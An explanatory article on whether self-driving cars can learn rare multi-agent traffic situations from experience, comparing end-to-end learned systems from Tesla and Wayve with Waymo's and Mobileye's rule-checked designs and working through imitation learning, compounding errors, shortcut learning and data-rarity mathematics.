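# Learned driving and hand-written safety rules: will self-driving cars learn rare traffic interactions from experience?

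## What the dispute is about and how driving software learns

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. Cameras, and in many designs radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), sense the surroundings many times a second. The driving policy is the part of the software that turns this data into a plan, which specifies only where the car should be over the next few seconds and how fast it should be going.

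Engineers can write rules for driving, or they can train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, to learn driving from examples or practice. Nearly every developer now uses learning for much of the job. The dispute is about how to handle rare and dangerous moments. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* lists Tesla and the British company Wayve among the builders of single networks that turn sensor data into steering. Both companies expect a network with enough driving experience to become a careful driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and Mobileye, the supplier behind a 2017 set of formal safety rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), want explicit limits on what a trained network can do.

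### A swerve around debris

An automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) in the middle lane of a motorway. A van is following too closely, 20 metres behind. In the next lane, a driver notices debris late, brakes to 20 metres per second, and swerves into the automated car's lane, 15 metres ahead of it.

The figures are invented, but the calculation is standard. A car that has to lose a speed difference Δv within a distance d must brake at Δv²/2d. If sensing and computing take half a second, the gap in front shrinks from 15 metres to 10 before the brakes engage, and the car then has to slow at 5 m/s², which is firm braking but well within the limit of about 8 m/s² for tyres on a dry road.

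Whether it is safe depends on how the van behind responds. The gap behind the car shrinks by Δv·t + Δv²/2b − Δv²/2a, where a is the car's braking, t the van driver's reaction time and b the van's braking. A van driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs to brake at about 3.3 m/s² to avoid a collision. A driver who was looking at a phone and takes 2.5 seconds would need 10 m/s², which the van cannot achieve, so it hits the car from behind. Harder braking by the car increases the risk of a rear collision. At 8 m/s², the automated car gains a few metres in front but loses them behind, and even the attentive van driver has to brake at 4.4 m/s².

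The right action depends just as much on the swerving driver, so it can't be worked out from positions and speeds alone. If that driver speeds up again once past the debris, light braking is enough. If the same car had come across at 15 metres per second instead of 20, the automated car could not have braked hard enough, and its only option would have been to steer aside, provided that the traffic on the other side left room. This is a rare multi-agent situation, meaning an infrequent event whose outcome depends on how two or more road users respond to one another.

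Something similar happened in San Francisco in April 2024. A motorcycle came up fast behind a Zoox test car, which had a safety driver aboard, and moved across the car's lane. The car wrongly predicted a collision and braked harder than necessary, and the motorcycle ran into the back of it, according to a recall document on the website of NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

A defensive driver would have dealt with most of the debris problem ten seconds earlier. Defensive driving means choosing a speed, distance and position that leave room for other people's mistakes. Here that means noticing the van and the car just ahead in the next lane, then easing off until the gap in front is large enough for another car to swerve into. Suppose the swerving car now arrives 45 metres ahead instead of 15. The automated car needs to brake at only 1.25 m/s², and the van driver with the phone at only about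 1.4. The useful action came before any danger was visible, and a recording of the drive would show nothing unusual.

Encountering debris while a van tailgates the car is one example of what engineers call the long tail, the very large set of driving situations that are each rare but together account for much of the risk.

### Modular, end-to-end and combined systems

A modular system splits the software into stages with defined interfaces. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, is a current example. Its description in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026) lists localisation (working out where the car is), perception, prediction, planning and control. In the debris case, the perception stage would output a car's size, position and speed. The prediction stage would add the car's likely paths for up to 8 seconds ahead, according to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts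 everything everywhere all at once*. The planning stage would then choose a response, and the control stage would convert it into brake pressure.

Engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next. After a crash, they can tell whether the software missed the debris or detected it and misjudged the driver. But Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that each stage has its own target. Developers tune detection for accuracy and planning for safety and comfort, while errors pass from one stage to the next and compound. Information is also lost between stages. If perception passes on only a box and a speed, the planner can't use the fact that the neighbouring vehicle's front wheels have started to turn.

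An end-to-end system is a single neural network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into a driving plan or into steering and braking commands. The idea dates to 1988, when a simple network called ALVINN computed steering from camera and laser range finder data. The best-known example today is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that version 12, in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. Version 15 began to reach customers in November 2026 (Teslarati, *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*, 2026).

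When a driving network is trained as a whole, the training software compares its output with a target and calculates gradients, which show how a small change to each adjustable value in the network would alter the error. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, said on social media that in Tesla's network gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", according to Teslarati. If the angle of the neighbour's front wheels helps to predict good driving, training can pick it up without anyone having thought of it. But engineers lose the fixed interfaces where they could have checked the software's intermediate results.

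A combined system, such as Waymo's, places a learned driving policy under a separate safety component. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes passing gradients through the entire main model during training, while also having the model output explicit objects and road layout that other software can verify. A separate onboard layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), calls this arrangement "non-negotiable".

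These labels overlap, because driving systems combine learning and written rules to different degrees. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded, since many systems described that way keep structured intermediate outputs and even safety filters. Zoox's modular stack relies on machine learning and also has an independent collision check with its own perception, so it shares a good deal with Waymo's design. Waymo's checking layer is itself partly learned. Even Tesla's release notes for version 15 contain what looks like a written rule: if a driver twice cancels the slowdown at a speed camera, the car stores the location and stops slowing there.

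Suppliers move along the spectrum too. Leggett (2026) reported in *Isuzu deploys Level 4 autonomous buses* that Isuzu's automated buses use software from the Japanese firm Tier IV. That software builds on Autoware, an open-source project that Autoware Foundation's *Autoware Overview* describes as modular, with "crisply defined interfaces". Yet Gullapalli (2025) reported that Tier IV planned to introduce an end-to-end architecture through the same platform from early 2026. Most deployed systems contain both learned and hand-written parts, and the current disagreement is over which should override the other when another car swerves in.

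### Three ways of training

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. Each training example pairs what the sensors registered at a given moment with what the driver did. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, training minimises the average of ℓ(π(s), a) over the recordings, where s is the situation, a the human's action, π(s) the network's action, and ℓ a measure of the difference between them. The formula has no term for collisions, and it gives a second of near-disaster the same weight as a second of empty road, which is far more common in the recordings. Guan and colleagues also describe how, once the policy drifts a little from what a human would have done, it reaches situations that are rare in the recordings, does worse there, and drifts further.

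Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to increase a score, the reward, that its designers specify. Each attempt produces data on the situation, the action taken and the reward that followed, and training uses these data to adjust the network to raise its expected total reward over time. Because this involves trying many unsafe actions, developers do it mostly in simulation. Whoever writes the reward must supply the human judgement that imitation learning takes from drivers. Chen and colleagues warn that simple rewards, such as progress plus avoiding collisions, can encourage risky driving. If the score counts only crashes and time saved, a policy that follows other cars closely without crashing scores higher than one that hangs back, even though it has less room to react when debris appears on the road.

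Chen and colleagues surveyed the field and found no end-to-end result from reinforcement learning that could compete with imitation. Developers have since begun using the two methods in sequence. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first stage in which the software copies competent human drivers and a second in which it is rewarded for larger safety margins and smoother driving, with extra training on rare scenes from the fleet or a simulator. They say that poor reward design or an unrealistic simulator can limit the second stage's benefits.

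Self-play is reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy under training control the other road users. A simulator needs some way to control the other cars, and replaying a recording is inadequate because the recorded traffic does not react to the automated car. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video. A recorded van would keep coming at the same speed however hard the automated car braked. Developers can instead train separate models of human traffic, or let copies of the policy drive the van and the swerving car as well. Self-play needs mostly maps, starting positions and a reward, and no human recordings. But training raises each copy's score in traffic made up of the other copies, so they may settle into habits that people do not share, such as counting on the van behind to brake in time.

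### With and without a human at the wheel

The same software can be used for driver assistance or for driverless operation. In driver assistance, the car may steer and brake for a whole journey, but a human supervises and remains responsible. SAE International, the engineering standards body, classifies this as Level 2. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has to watch or take over, though at Level 4 the car can operate this way only in certain areas and conditions. Remote staff may still help. For example, Zoox employs people who can suggest another route to a vehicle that cannot determine how to proceed, but they do not drive it.

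Tesla now runs both supervised and driverless cars. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* says the feature requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. The company also runs a robotaxi service in parts of six US metropolitan areas. By the end of September 2026, the service had covered nearly 2 million miles without a supervising driver, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars still carry safety drivers. Tesla said customers' own cars might join the service unsupervised in the second quarter of 2027, and Elon Musk has since spoken of trials as early as December 2026, as Teslarati's *Tesla's Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model* reported. Waymo's 200 million miles are all driverless. A supervised mile is evidence about the software and the human together.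 If an alert supervisor sees the debris and backs off, the software's own response is not tested.

### Three separate questions

People on both sides tend to argue about three things as though they were one.

One question is whether a network can learn the behaviour at all. It can if some setting of its adjustable values would make the car drive well in the debris case, and if training could find that setting given any data we chose, including thousands of staged swerves with every kind of van driver behind.

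Someone can firmly believe that software can learn defensive driving and still doubt that everyday driving data will teach it, because a fleet mostly records uneventful traffic. Nebot and Berrio Perez lean towards end-to-end learning, but they accept that examples of rare cases may be "sparse or absent" and that humans respond inconsistently when such cases occur. They propose deliberately adding rare cases to the data.

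A driving policy might have learned to handle a rare interaction, such as a swerve, even though its developer has no good evidence that it has. Zoox's main safety measure is an estimate of miles per collision, injury and fatality, and the company concedes that such a measure does not cover rare collision-avoidance scenarios. These happen so seldom that failing them would barely change the average, so Zoox keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies in which the car has to do at least as well as a human driver. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) explains that Zoox also relies on simulation because its purpose-built vehicle has no human controls, which kept the company from building up supervised miles in it as Waymo had done with its own cars.

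Tesla's announcement of version 15 shows how easily these questions get confused. The company claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases", and its release notes tie the number to the rate of critical interventions, which is Tesla's own count of how often somebody or something had to step in. The improvement may well reflect real learning, but readers cannot tell from the number whether ordinary driving or synthetic scenes produced it. The number is also weak evidence of how the software would handle a swerve that no supervisor happened to encounter.

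## The case that experience will teach defensive driving

Tesla and Wayve both begin by arguing that driving is full of small trade-offs that most people handle well but nobody can write down as rules. For example, braking late for an obstacle is uncomfortable but braking early is slow, and the right moment to brake differs between walking pace and motorway speed. Elluswamy explained in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that Tesla gave up its modular software because "codifying human values is really difficult".

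Elluswamy's favourite example is a Tesla on a two-way road that steers into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A rule against entering that lane would forbid this. A second rule, to avoid puddles, would conflict with the first, and resolving the conflict would take more rules about whether anything is coming and whether the car can see far enough to tell. He calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He expects a network trained on human driving to learn to make them as people do.

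Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, also makes the common complaint that information gets lost between modules. He showed a car waiting for some chickens to cross, including a straggler, and another car backing away from geese standing in the road. The birds' legs show what they are about to do, and he joked that a modular system would need a "chicken leg detector". Modular systems can also lose information about uncertainty. If it is unclear whether a neighbouring car is drifting or swerving, but the perception stage passes on only its best guess, the planner can't account for the uncertainty by slowing down. A single network can carry that uncertainty through to the braking decision.

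Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, makes much the same case in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He adds that adding a learned system to a rule-based one often gives "the worst of both worlds", whereas Waymo holds roughly the opposite view.

### How caution could get from recordings into a network

Human drivers already drive defensively much of the time. They hang back from a weaving car and lift off the accelerator when a ball rolls into the road. Each of these habits appears in a recording as a small change of speed shortly after a visible cue. Training the network to match the recording teaches it to associate the slowdown with the cue, and a large network has the capacity to learn thousands of such cues.

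That accounts for familiar dangers. For rare ones, the argument relies on their resemblance to familiar ones. A car may turn faster than a lane change requires because it has hit ice, burst a tyre or swerved around debris, and it looks much the same in all three cases. If the network computes one internal signal for all three, the braking it learned from skids will carry over to swerves around debris. The training data then needs to contain the parts of a rare situation, but not the whole situation.

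Kendall's whole approach depends on this step. He says that no data set will contain everything, and that a system with unlimited data would be little more than a lookup table. Tesla's Elluswamy (2026) offered China as evidence in a June version of *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*. He said the first software the company shipped there was developed with "literally zero China data", yet it coped with narrow mountain roads and, on one of them, reversed a long way to let another car pass.

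### What the demonstrations show

Tesla's best clip shows a car ahead on a motorway losing grip, spinning into the barrier and bouncing back into the Tesla's lane. The Tesla's software called for about 4 m/s² of braking before the other car hit the barrier, while it was still moving out of the Tesla's path. Software that only projected the car's current motion forward would have treated it as less and less of a danger. Another clip, from the driverless robotaxi fleet, shows a car swerving around cyclists who have just fallen in front of it, then returning to its lane.

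Wayve's examples are less dramatic. During a ride before the interview, its car edged forward at blind turns until its cameras could see, then went. Kendall says the cars also slow down in London fog.

These clips are a fair answer to the claim that a trained network can only react at the last second. But a car that braked hard at every odd lane change would have produced the same motorway video, and braking hard for no reason is dangerous when a van is close behind. To judge whether the software can tell real danger from harmless wobbles, we would need to know how often it brakes for the wobbles and how many real spins it catches late. Elluswamy gave neither figure, and the clips were chosen for a keynote, where companies show their successes.

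The clips also differ in how much evidence they give about rare events. Edging out at a blind turn is defensive driving in the full sense, because it comes before any visible threat, but human drivers do it every day, so a network has plenty of examples to copy. A spinning car is rare, but in that clip the software reacted early to something that had already gone wrong. Neither clip shows a car making room for a swerve that might not happen. Calling the behaviour "untaught" could also mislead. Nobody at Wayve wrote a rule for edging forward, but Kendall says the company deliberately trains its system to simulate what will happen next, and he credits the behaviour to that training.

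### The Bitter Lesson

Elluswamy describes end-to-end driving as "on the right side of the bitter lesson", a reference to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while. Then search and learning, general methods that could use ever more computing power, outperformed those systems.

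This argument deserves some weight as a forecast of which kind of software will drive best on average. Hand-written driving rules closely resemble the hand-written chess knowledge that lost to other methods. But a chess or Go program can play any number of games and lose most of them without harm, and the winner of each game is certain. Driving software can learn about motorway pile-ups that way only in a simulator.

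Sutton's later remarks give little support to anyone who relies on recordings. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, he complained that language models learn from "here's a situation, and here's what a person did", which he does not count as learning from experience. Behaviour cloning learns in exactly this way. Recordings of people are also human knowledge, so on his account trial and error should eventually beat both hand-written rules and imitation. Patel replied that imitation gives trial and error a sensible starting point to improve on, and developers who train in two stages are assuming he is right. Sutton also distrusts simulators as a substitute for the world. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more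 complex than any simulator.

### How small errors compound

The oldest technical objection to imitation is the drift mentioned earlier, in which one small error leads to the next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get. Suppose a policy makes T decisions in a row and, in the situations human drivers get into, departs from the human's choice with probability ε. If each bad decision adds at most 1 to the total loss, the expected extra loss can grow with εT².

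Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong. Over ten seconds, T is 100 and ε is 0.001. If the car recovers at once from every mistake, the expected number of bad decisions is εT, or 0.1. If instead the first mistake puts the car in a situation no human driver has been in, and every later decision is bad, the expected number is much higher. The chance that the car has made a mistake by step t is 1 − 0.999^t, and adding this up over 100 steps gives about 4.9 bad decisions. Over 20 seconds, the expected number doubles to 0.2 if the car recovers, but almost quadruples to about 18.8 if it doesn't.

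Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a fix called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert records what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches, and the developer adds those answers to the training data and trains again. After enough rounds, the training data includes the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost then grows only with uεT. Here ε now measures errors in those situations, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

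In driving, u depends heavily on the traffic situation. It is small when a good driver could correct a mistake within a few steps. If a car swerves in 15 metres ahead while a van is 20 metres behind, one late decision may be impossible to correct, and interactive correction loses much of its advantage. With 45 metres of clear road, the same mistake has almost no effect. Defensive driving helps keep u small, so the mathematics is most favourable when the policy already has the defensive habit it is supposed to learn.

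Each driver takeover in Tesla's supervised fleet provides a rough version of the correction step. The feedback is less complete than in DAgger, where an expert labels every moment, because drivers intervene only when something feels wrong.

How far errors compound in a very large network depends on which of three cases applies, according to *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021). If the network can reproduce the human's choices exactly and data is plentiful, ε falls to zero and nothing compounds. Tesla and Wayve are in effect optimistic that big networks are approaching this case. If some error remains and humans never visit the situations it leads to, plain imitation cannot avoid the T² growth. In the intermediate case, humans do visit those situations, but less often than the learner does. The extra cost is then at most CuεT, where C is the largest ratio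 of the learner's frequency to the human's. A policy that ends up boxed in between two lorries 50 times as often as people do would have a C of at least 50. The paper shows that a good simulator can remove the C without further help from an expert.

More recent theoretical results are less favorable for continuous actions such as steering and braking. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some such problems the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the recordings are easy to fit, and that longer demonstrations do not help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats this as proof that changing the learning procedure alone is not enough, and studies changes to how the demonstrations are collected and how the policy issues its actions.

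These are all worst cases, and most driving is easier. A car that drifts ten centimetres within its lane is still somewhere that thousands of people have driven. The worst case becomes more plausible as the scene becomes more unusual.

### Shortcuts

Most drivers who see debris in the road brake, so in recordings a human's braking nearly always coincides with other cars' brake lights. Those lights are large, bright and much easier to detect than a piece of exhaust pipe on grey tarmac. Training can therefore greatly reduce the network's error by linking braking to the other cars' lights and mostly ignoring the pipe. Engineers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on something that accompanies the cause in the data instead of on the cause itself.

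Watching brake lights is a good habit, and a policy with this shortcut would appear to drive safely nearly all the time. It would fail when the car is the first to reach the debris, or when the driver in the next lane hasn't noticed it either, as in the swerve described earlier. Testing the policy on more recordings of the same kind would not expose the fault, because the shortcut works in those recordings too.

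Spencer and colleagues describe a version in which the misleading cue is the car's own last action. Human drivers who are braking are almost always still braking a tenth of a second later, so a network can predict the recordings extremely well by repeating the last action. When a network with this shortcut drives a car and brakes once by mistake, it keeps braking.

Mauricio Muñoz of AI Sweden thinks end-to-end systems are especially prone to learning shortcuts. He says in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that a network that takes in everything has more shortcuts available than a module with one small job that an engineer can inspect. Elluswamy accepts the danger. He estimates that 30 seconds of camera video amounts to about two billion units of input, from which the network has to produce two numbers, for steering and acceleration. He worries about a car that brakes because tree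 branches are shaking.

More data can help. Spencer and colleagues argue that a system with unlimited data covering every kind of situation would not settle on the shortcut, since the shortcut would sometimes be wrong. The benefit of more data depends on how many recordings contain the cue or the cause without the other, such as debris with no brake lights or brake lights with no debris. Another million hours in which they occur together would not make the system less likely to learn the shortcut.

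### Caution produces no event

Defensive driving has a peculiarity that makes it harder to learn from logs than, say, stopping at red lights. When it works, nothing happens.

A network might learn from 10,000 recordings of a car with a van close behind and another car just ahead in the next lane. In 2,000 of them the driver eases off, and in 8,000 the driver carries on. A swerve follows in only one. The other 9,999 end the same way whatever the driver did, so they give almost no evidence that easing off was the better choice. If the scenes look alike to the network, copying the most common action means carrying on, while copying the average means slowing only a fifth as much as the drivers who eased off, which is too little to be much use.

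Selecting interesting clips can make this worse. Tesla's cars choose footage using preset triggers, small networks that look for particular scenes, and comparisons between what the software predicted and what happened. A trigger that fires on hard braking will mostly collect clips of drivers who had left themselves too little room, because the driver who had left 45 metres brakes gently and sets nothing off. The resulting library would include few examples of the habits that make last-second rescues unnecessary, even though it had many examples of the rescues.

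A network that copies human drivers can learn a precaution without any record of what it prevents. Nearly every driver slows down in fog, for example, so the network learns to slow down too. The remaining problem is precautions that only some drivers take, which a developer can address by training only on careful drivers. But someone then has to define "careful", which means writing down at least some of the values that were supposed to be too hard to write down.

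### The developers' remedies, then and now

Developers have known since at least the late 2010s that recordings of ordinary driving consist mostly of routine situations. Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a network trained on 30 hours of human driving in Cambridge, much of it spent going straight or sitting in traffic. Wayve found that naive training on such data produces a model that drives straight ahead at the average speed, so it rebalanced the data to give rarer manoeuvres equal weight. It also concluded that a robust policy would have to learn from mistakes as well as demonstrations.

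Waymo had by then tried adding artificial mistakes to the training data. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale shifted the car's recorded path to create situations the human driver had never been in, including collisions and departures from the road. They penalized the network for those outcomes, in addition to the usual reward for copying the driver. They also hid the car's past motion from the network during part of the training, so that it could not simply continue that motion.

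Today's remedies are similar but much larger in scale. Elluswamy says Tesla's fleet could supply 500 years of driving a day. That is about 4.4 million hours, so an interaction that occurs once in a million hours would turn up about four times a day, if the selection software recognised it. Wayve clusters its data to find anomalies and trains on the situations its system handles badly. Both companies also train networks that generate artificial driving scenes. Tesla's engineers can use theirs to make a neighbouring car cut in, replay an old failure with new software, and penalise collisions.

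A simulator partly solves the problem of the missing event. It can run the same approach to the debris twice, once with the car easing off and once without, and score both. But the scores are only as reliable as the simulated drivers are realistic. If they swerve too often, training will produce an overcautious car, and if they hardly ever swerve, it will produce one that carries on like the 8,000.

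These replies have moved far from the idea that a network will pick up defensive driving from everyday traffic. Elluswamy calls most fleet data "boring" and says storing all of it would be a waste. Tesla and Wayve instead defend learning from data that people have searched, weighted and partly invented, with penalties that people have chosen.

Missy Cummings, who studies AI and robotics at George Mason University, doubts that even this is enough. She told Yoshida that end-to-end learning is fine while conditions are normal or "just outside one standard deviation", but that such cars could fail when a scene doesn't match the patterns they have seen. Tesla's experience in China is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Chinese mountain roads were in one sense outside the training data, but they were made of familiar pieces (a narrow lane, an oncoming car, a gap to reverse into),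 and shared structure is supposed to help in such cases. Her objection still applies when familiar pieces interact in unfamiliar ways, such as in a swerve whose outcome depends on whether the driver of the van is looking at a phone.

Cummings framed her objection as a warning and offered no measurement. Test results would change the argument, and she said companies that claim a car can do something should be able to point to them. Elluswamy considers evaluation his hardest problem. He told his audience in June that a car can drive for a year without fault and then have one failure that stops the whole programme.

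## How much data a rare interaction needs: theory and scaling measurements

Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. If a dangerous interaction happens once in every 100 million miles on average, they have probably met it about twice. But if these events are independent, there is about a 14% chance (e⁻²) that the cars have never met it.

An event that happens once in 100 million miles is about as rare as a death from human driving, according to the transport engineers Liu and Feng (2022) in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The table shows how often different amounts of driving would produce an event that rare.

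| Driving | Miles | Expected encounters |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 10,000 a year | one in 10,000 years |
| Tesla's driverless service up to September 2026 | nearly 2 million in total | 0.02 |
| Waymo's driverless service | 200 million in total | 2 |
| Tesla's whole fleet | about 130 million a day | 1.3 a day |

The last row uses Elluswamy's estimate that Tesla's fleet could supply 500 years of driving a day, and an assumed average speed of 30 miles per hour. At that rate Tesla could collect nearly 500 examples a year, if its software recognised them. So a robotaxi company that waits for events this rare will run short of them, but a very large fleet will not.

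### When several people must each do something unusual

Interactions between road users can be much rarer than any of the conditions that produce them. In the debris example, suppose, again with invented figures, that a car swerves in dangerously close once in 100,000 miles, a van follows within 20 metres 1% of the time, and the van's driver is looking at a phone 5% of the time. If the three are independent, their probabilities multiply, and they coincide once in 200 million miles. If a lorry must also be blocking the escape lane, which happens 10% of the time, the figure becomes 2 billion miles. Waymo's whole history would then have a one in ten chance of including a single case.

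But the ingredients often share a cause. Suppose all the tailgating and all the swerves happen in dense traffic, which makes up a tenth of driving. A van is then close behind 10% of the time there, instead of 1%, and the three-way coincidence happens once in 20 million miles, ten times as often as before. A shared cause can also make a coincidence rarer. If the van driver has seen the debris too, he has probably put the phone down and started to brake.

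An estimate that multiplies probabilities can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The difference also matters for learning. Dense traffic is visible and common, so a network can learn from everyday driving to leave more room in it, but a car can detect almost no sign that the driver of the van behind it is glancing at a phone.

### Why most recordings say little about the event

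Training may not make good use of a rare event even when there is a recording of it. Liu and Feng argue in the published version of *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that the useful examples get buried under ordinary ones.

Each training step estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. Let ρ be the share of examples that contain the rare event. If the network already handles ordinary driving, the gradients from ordinary examples cancel out on average. Those examples then only add noise to the estimate, and the useful direction comes entirely from the rare ones.

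Liu and Feng's theorem compares two estimates of the gradient, one that uses every example and one that sets the contribution of ordinary examples to zero. Both are correct on average. If rare and ordinary examples produce gradients of similar size, the first estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the second, where ρ is the fraction of examples that contain the rare event. For an event that appears in one example per million, the variance is at least a million times higher. With batches of 1,000 examples, about 999 in 1,000 batches would not contain the event, and the network would still update its weights after each one.

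The theorem's two conditions are most likely to hold at different stages of training. Liu and Feng note that gradients are most likely to be of similar size at the beginning, when the network's values are still random. But ordinary examples don't cancel out then, because the network is still learning ordinary driving from them. Later they may well cancel out, but by then the rare examples should produce larger gradients, since those are the ones the network gets wrong. If the squared gradient of a rare example is 100 times that of an ordinary one, the penalty falls from a million to about 10,000, which is still a serious handicap. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly.

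The problem also gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. According to Liu and Feng, techniques for rebalancing lopsided data can usually handle up to about 1,000 ordinary examples per rare one, but the ratio in safety-critical driving often exceeds a million. Training only on crashes would not work either, because the policy also needs to learn from near misses, in which some action prevented a crash, as they explain in the 2022 version of their paper.

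### Signal against noise

Two Mobileye professors, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, have tried to calculate how many examples it takes to learn a rare interaction. They published their derivation, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, on the company's website in May 2026.

The analysis covers a small network with one hidden layer that must choose between two answers. Nine in ten inputs are of a common type for which both answers are correct, and the data show one or the other at random. In driving, this might be a parked van that a driver could pass now or wait behind for a moment. The remaining tenth consists of many different rare cases, each with one correct answer. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network slightly after each example.

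A rare case that makes up a fraction p of all examples appears about pT times in T training steps. Each time, it pushes one particular value in the network in the same direction, so the signal is proportional to pT.

The common examples also push on that value. Their answers are random, so the pushes cancel on average, but as with coin tosses, T steps usually leave a remainder of about √T. In a space of d dimensions, a push in a random direction has a component of only about 1/√d along any chosen direction, so the noise in the value is about √(T/d).

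Dividing the signal by the noise gives

pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td).

The network can learn the case reliably once this ratio reaches about 1, so T must be on the order of 1/(d·p²). A case ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many examples.

Whether this is a problem depends on d. Suppose p = 10⁻⁶. Training then needs about 1/p, or a million, examples to include the case once. If d is 1,000, the formula gives a billion examples, which would include the case about 1,000 times. If d is 10 million, the formula gives only 100,000, fewer than are needed to include the case once, so the noise stops mattering and a million examples are enough. The quadratic requirement exceeds 1/p only when p is below 1/d.

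Suppose an event occurs once in 100 million miles, a developer makes one training example from every 1.5 seconds of driving at 30 miles per hour, and each event fills four examples. Then p is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is below 1/d in both cases. If d is 10 million, training needs about 50 events, which Tesla's fleet could supply in under six weeks. If d is 1,000, training needs about 500,000 events, which would take the same fleet about a thousand years.

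Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call d "the dimension of the problem" but do not say how large it is for a driving network. In their small network, d is the length of the input vector. A large network has no single equivalent. Its layers may be thousands of units wide, while it has millions or more adjustable values in total, and the derivation doesn't show which number to use. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the amount of data needed grows than for predicting how much a real car needs.

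It also shows how much a developer could gain from changing the mixture. Discarding 999 of every 1,000 ordinary examples makes p about 1,000 times larger. With d at 1,000, the number of events needed falls from 500,000 to 500. This is the reasoning behind Mobileye's own remedy, an automated search for rare failures to train on.

### From one rare case to the whole tail

A self-driving car has to handle a great many rare cases, so the most important measure is how fast its total error falls as data accumulate. Liu and Feng consider the exact shape of the long tail inessential, since rarity causes the difficulty whatever the shape. In Mobileye's derivation, however, the shape determines how fast the error falls.

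Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua rank the cases from most to least common and assume a Zipf distribution, in which the case at rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β). The closer β is to 1, the heavier the tail. Suppose training has mastered every case down to rank i. The remaining error ε is the combined probability of everything rarer, which is about i^(1−β). Rearranging this gives the probability of the next case to be learned:

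p ≈ ε^(β/(β−1)).

Putting that into T ≈ 1/(d·p²) gives

T ≈ 1/(d·ε^(2β/(β−1))),

so the error falls in proportion to T^(−α), with α = (β−1)/2β.

Halving the error takes 16 times as much data when β = 2 (α = 0.25) and about 1,000 times as much when β = 1.25 (α = 0.1).

Gradient noise accounts for only part of the slow progress, because a heavy tail slows learning even without it. A learner that mastered every case after a single sighting would need T ≈ 1/p, which gives α = (β−1)/β. For β = 1.25, α is 0.2, so this learner would still need 32 times as much data to halve the error.

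The derivation does not show that β is 1.25 for driving. In a companion post, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) note that this value gives an exponent of exactly 0.1, which they call the "empirical ballpark". The argument therefore depends on whether real networks improve that slowly.

### What the construction leaves out

The appendix allows the correct response to each rare case in Mobileye's model to be picked at random, independently of the others, so a network can learn nothing about the thousandth case from the other 999. Kendall and Elluswamy, by contrast, expect a network to handle a strange situation because it resembles familiar ones. Mobileye's model excludes this kind of generalization by assumption, so the model isn't evidence that it won't happen.

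Sharing what is learned across rare cases would greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose 100 of these cases call for the same response and the network represents them in the same way. Their probabilities add up, making p 100 times larger and reducing the data requirement by a factor of 10,000. With an initial p of 10⁻⁶ and d = 1,000, the requirement drops from a billion examples to 100,000. People evidently do something similar. Liu and Feng note that a learner driver typically has less than a hundred hours of training, and they list better generalisation among the possible ways to overcome the curse of rarity.

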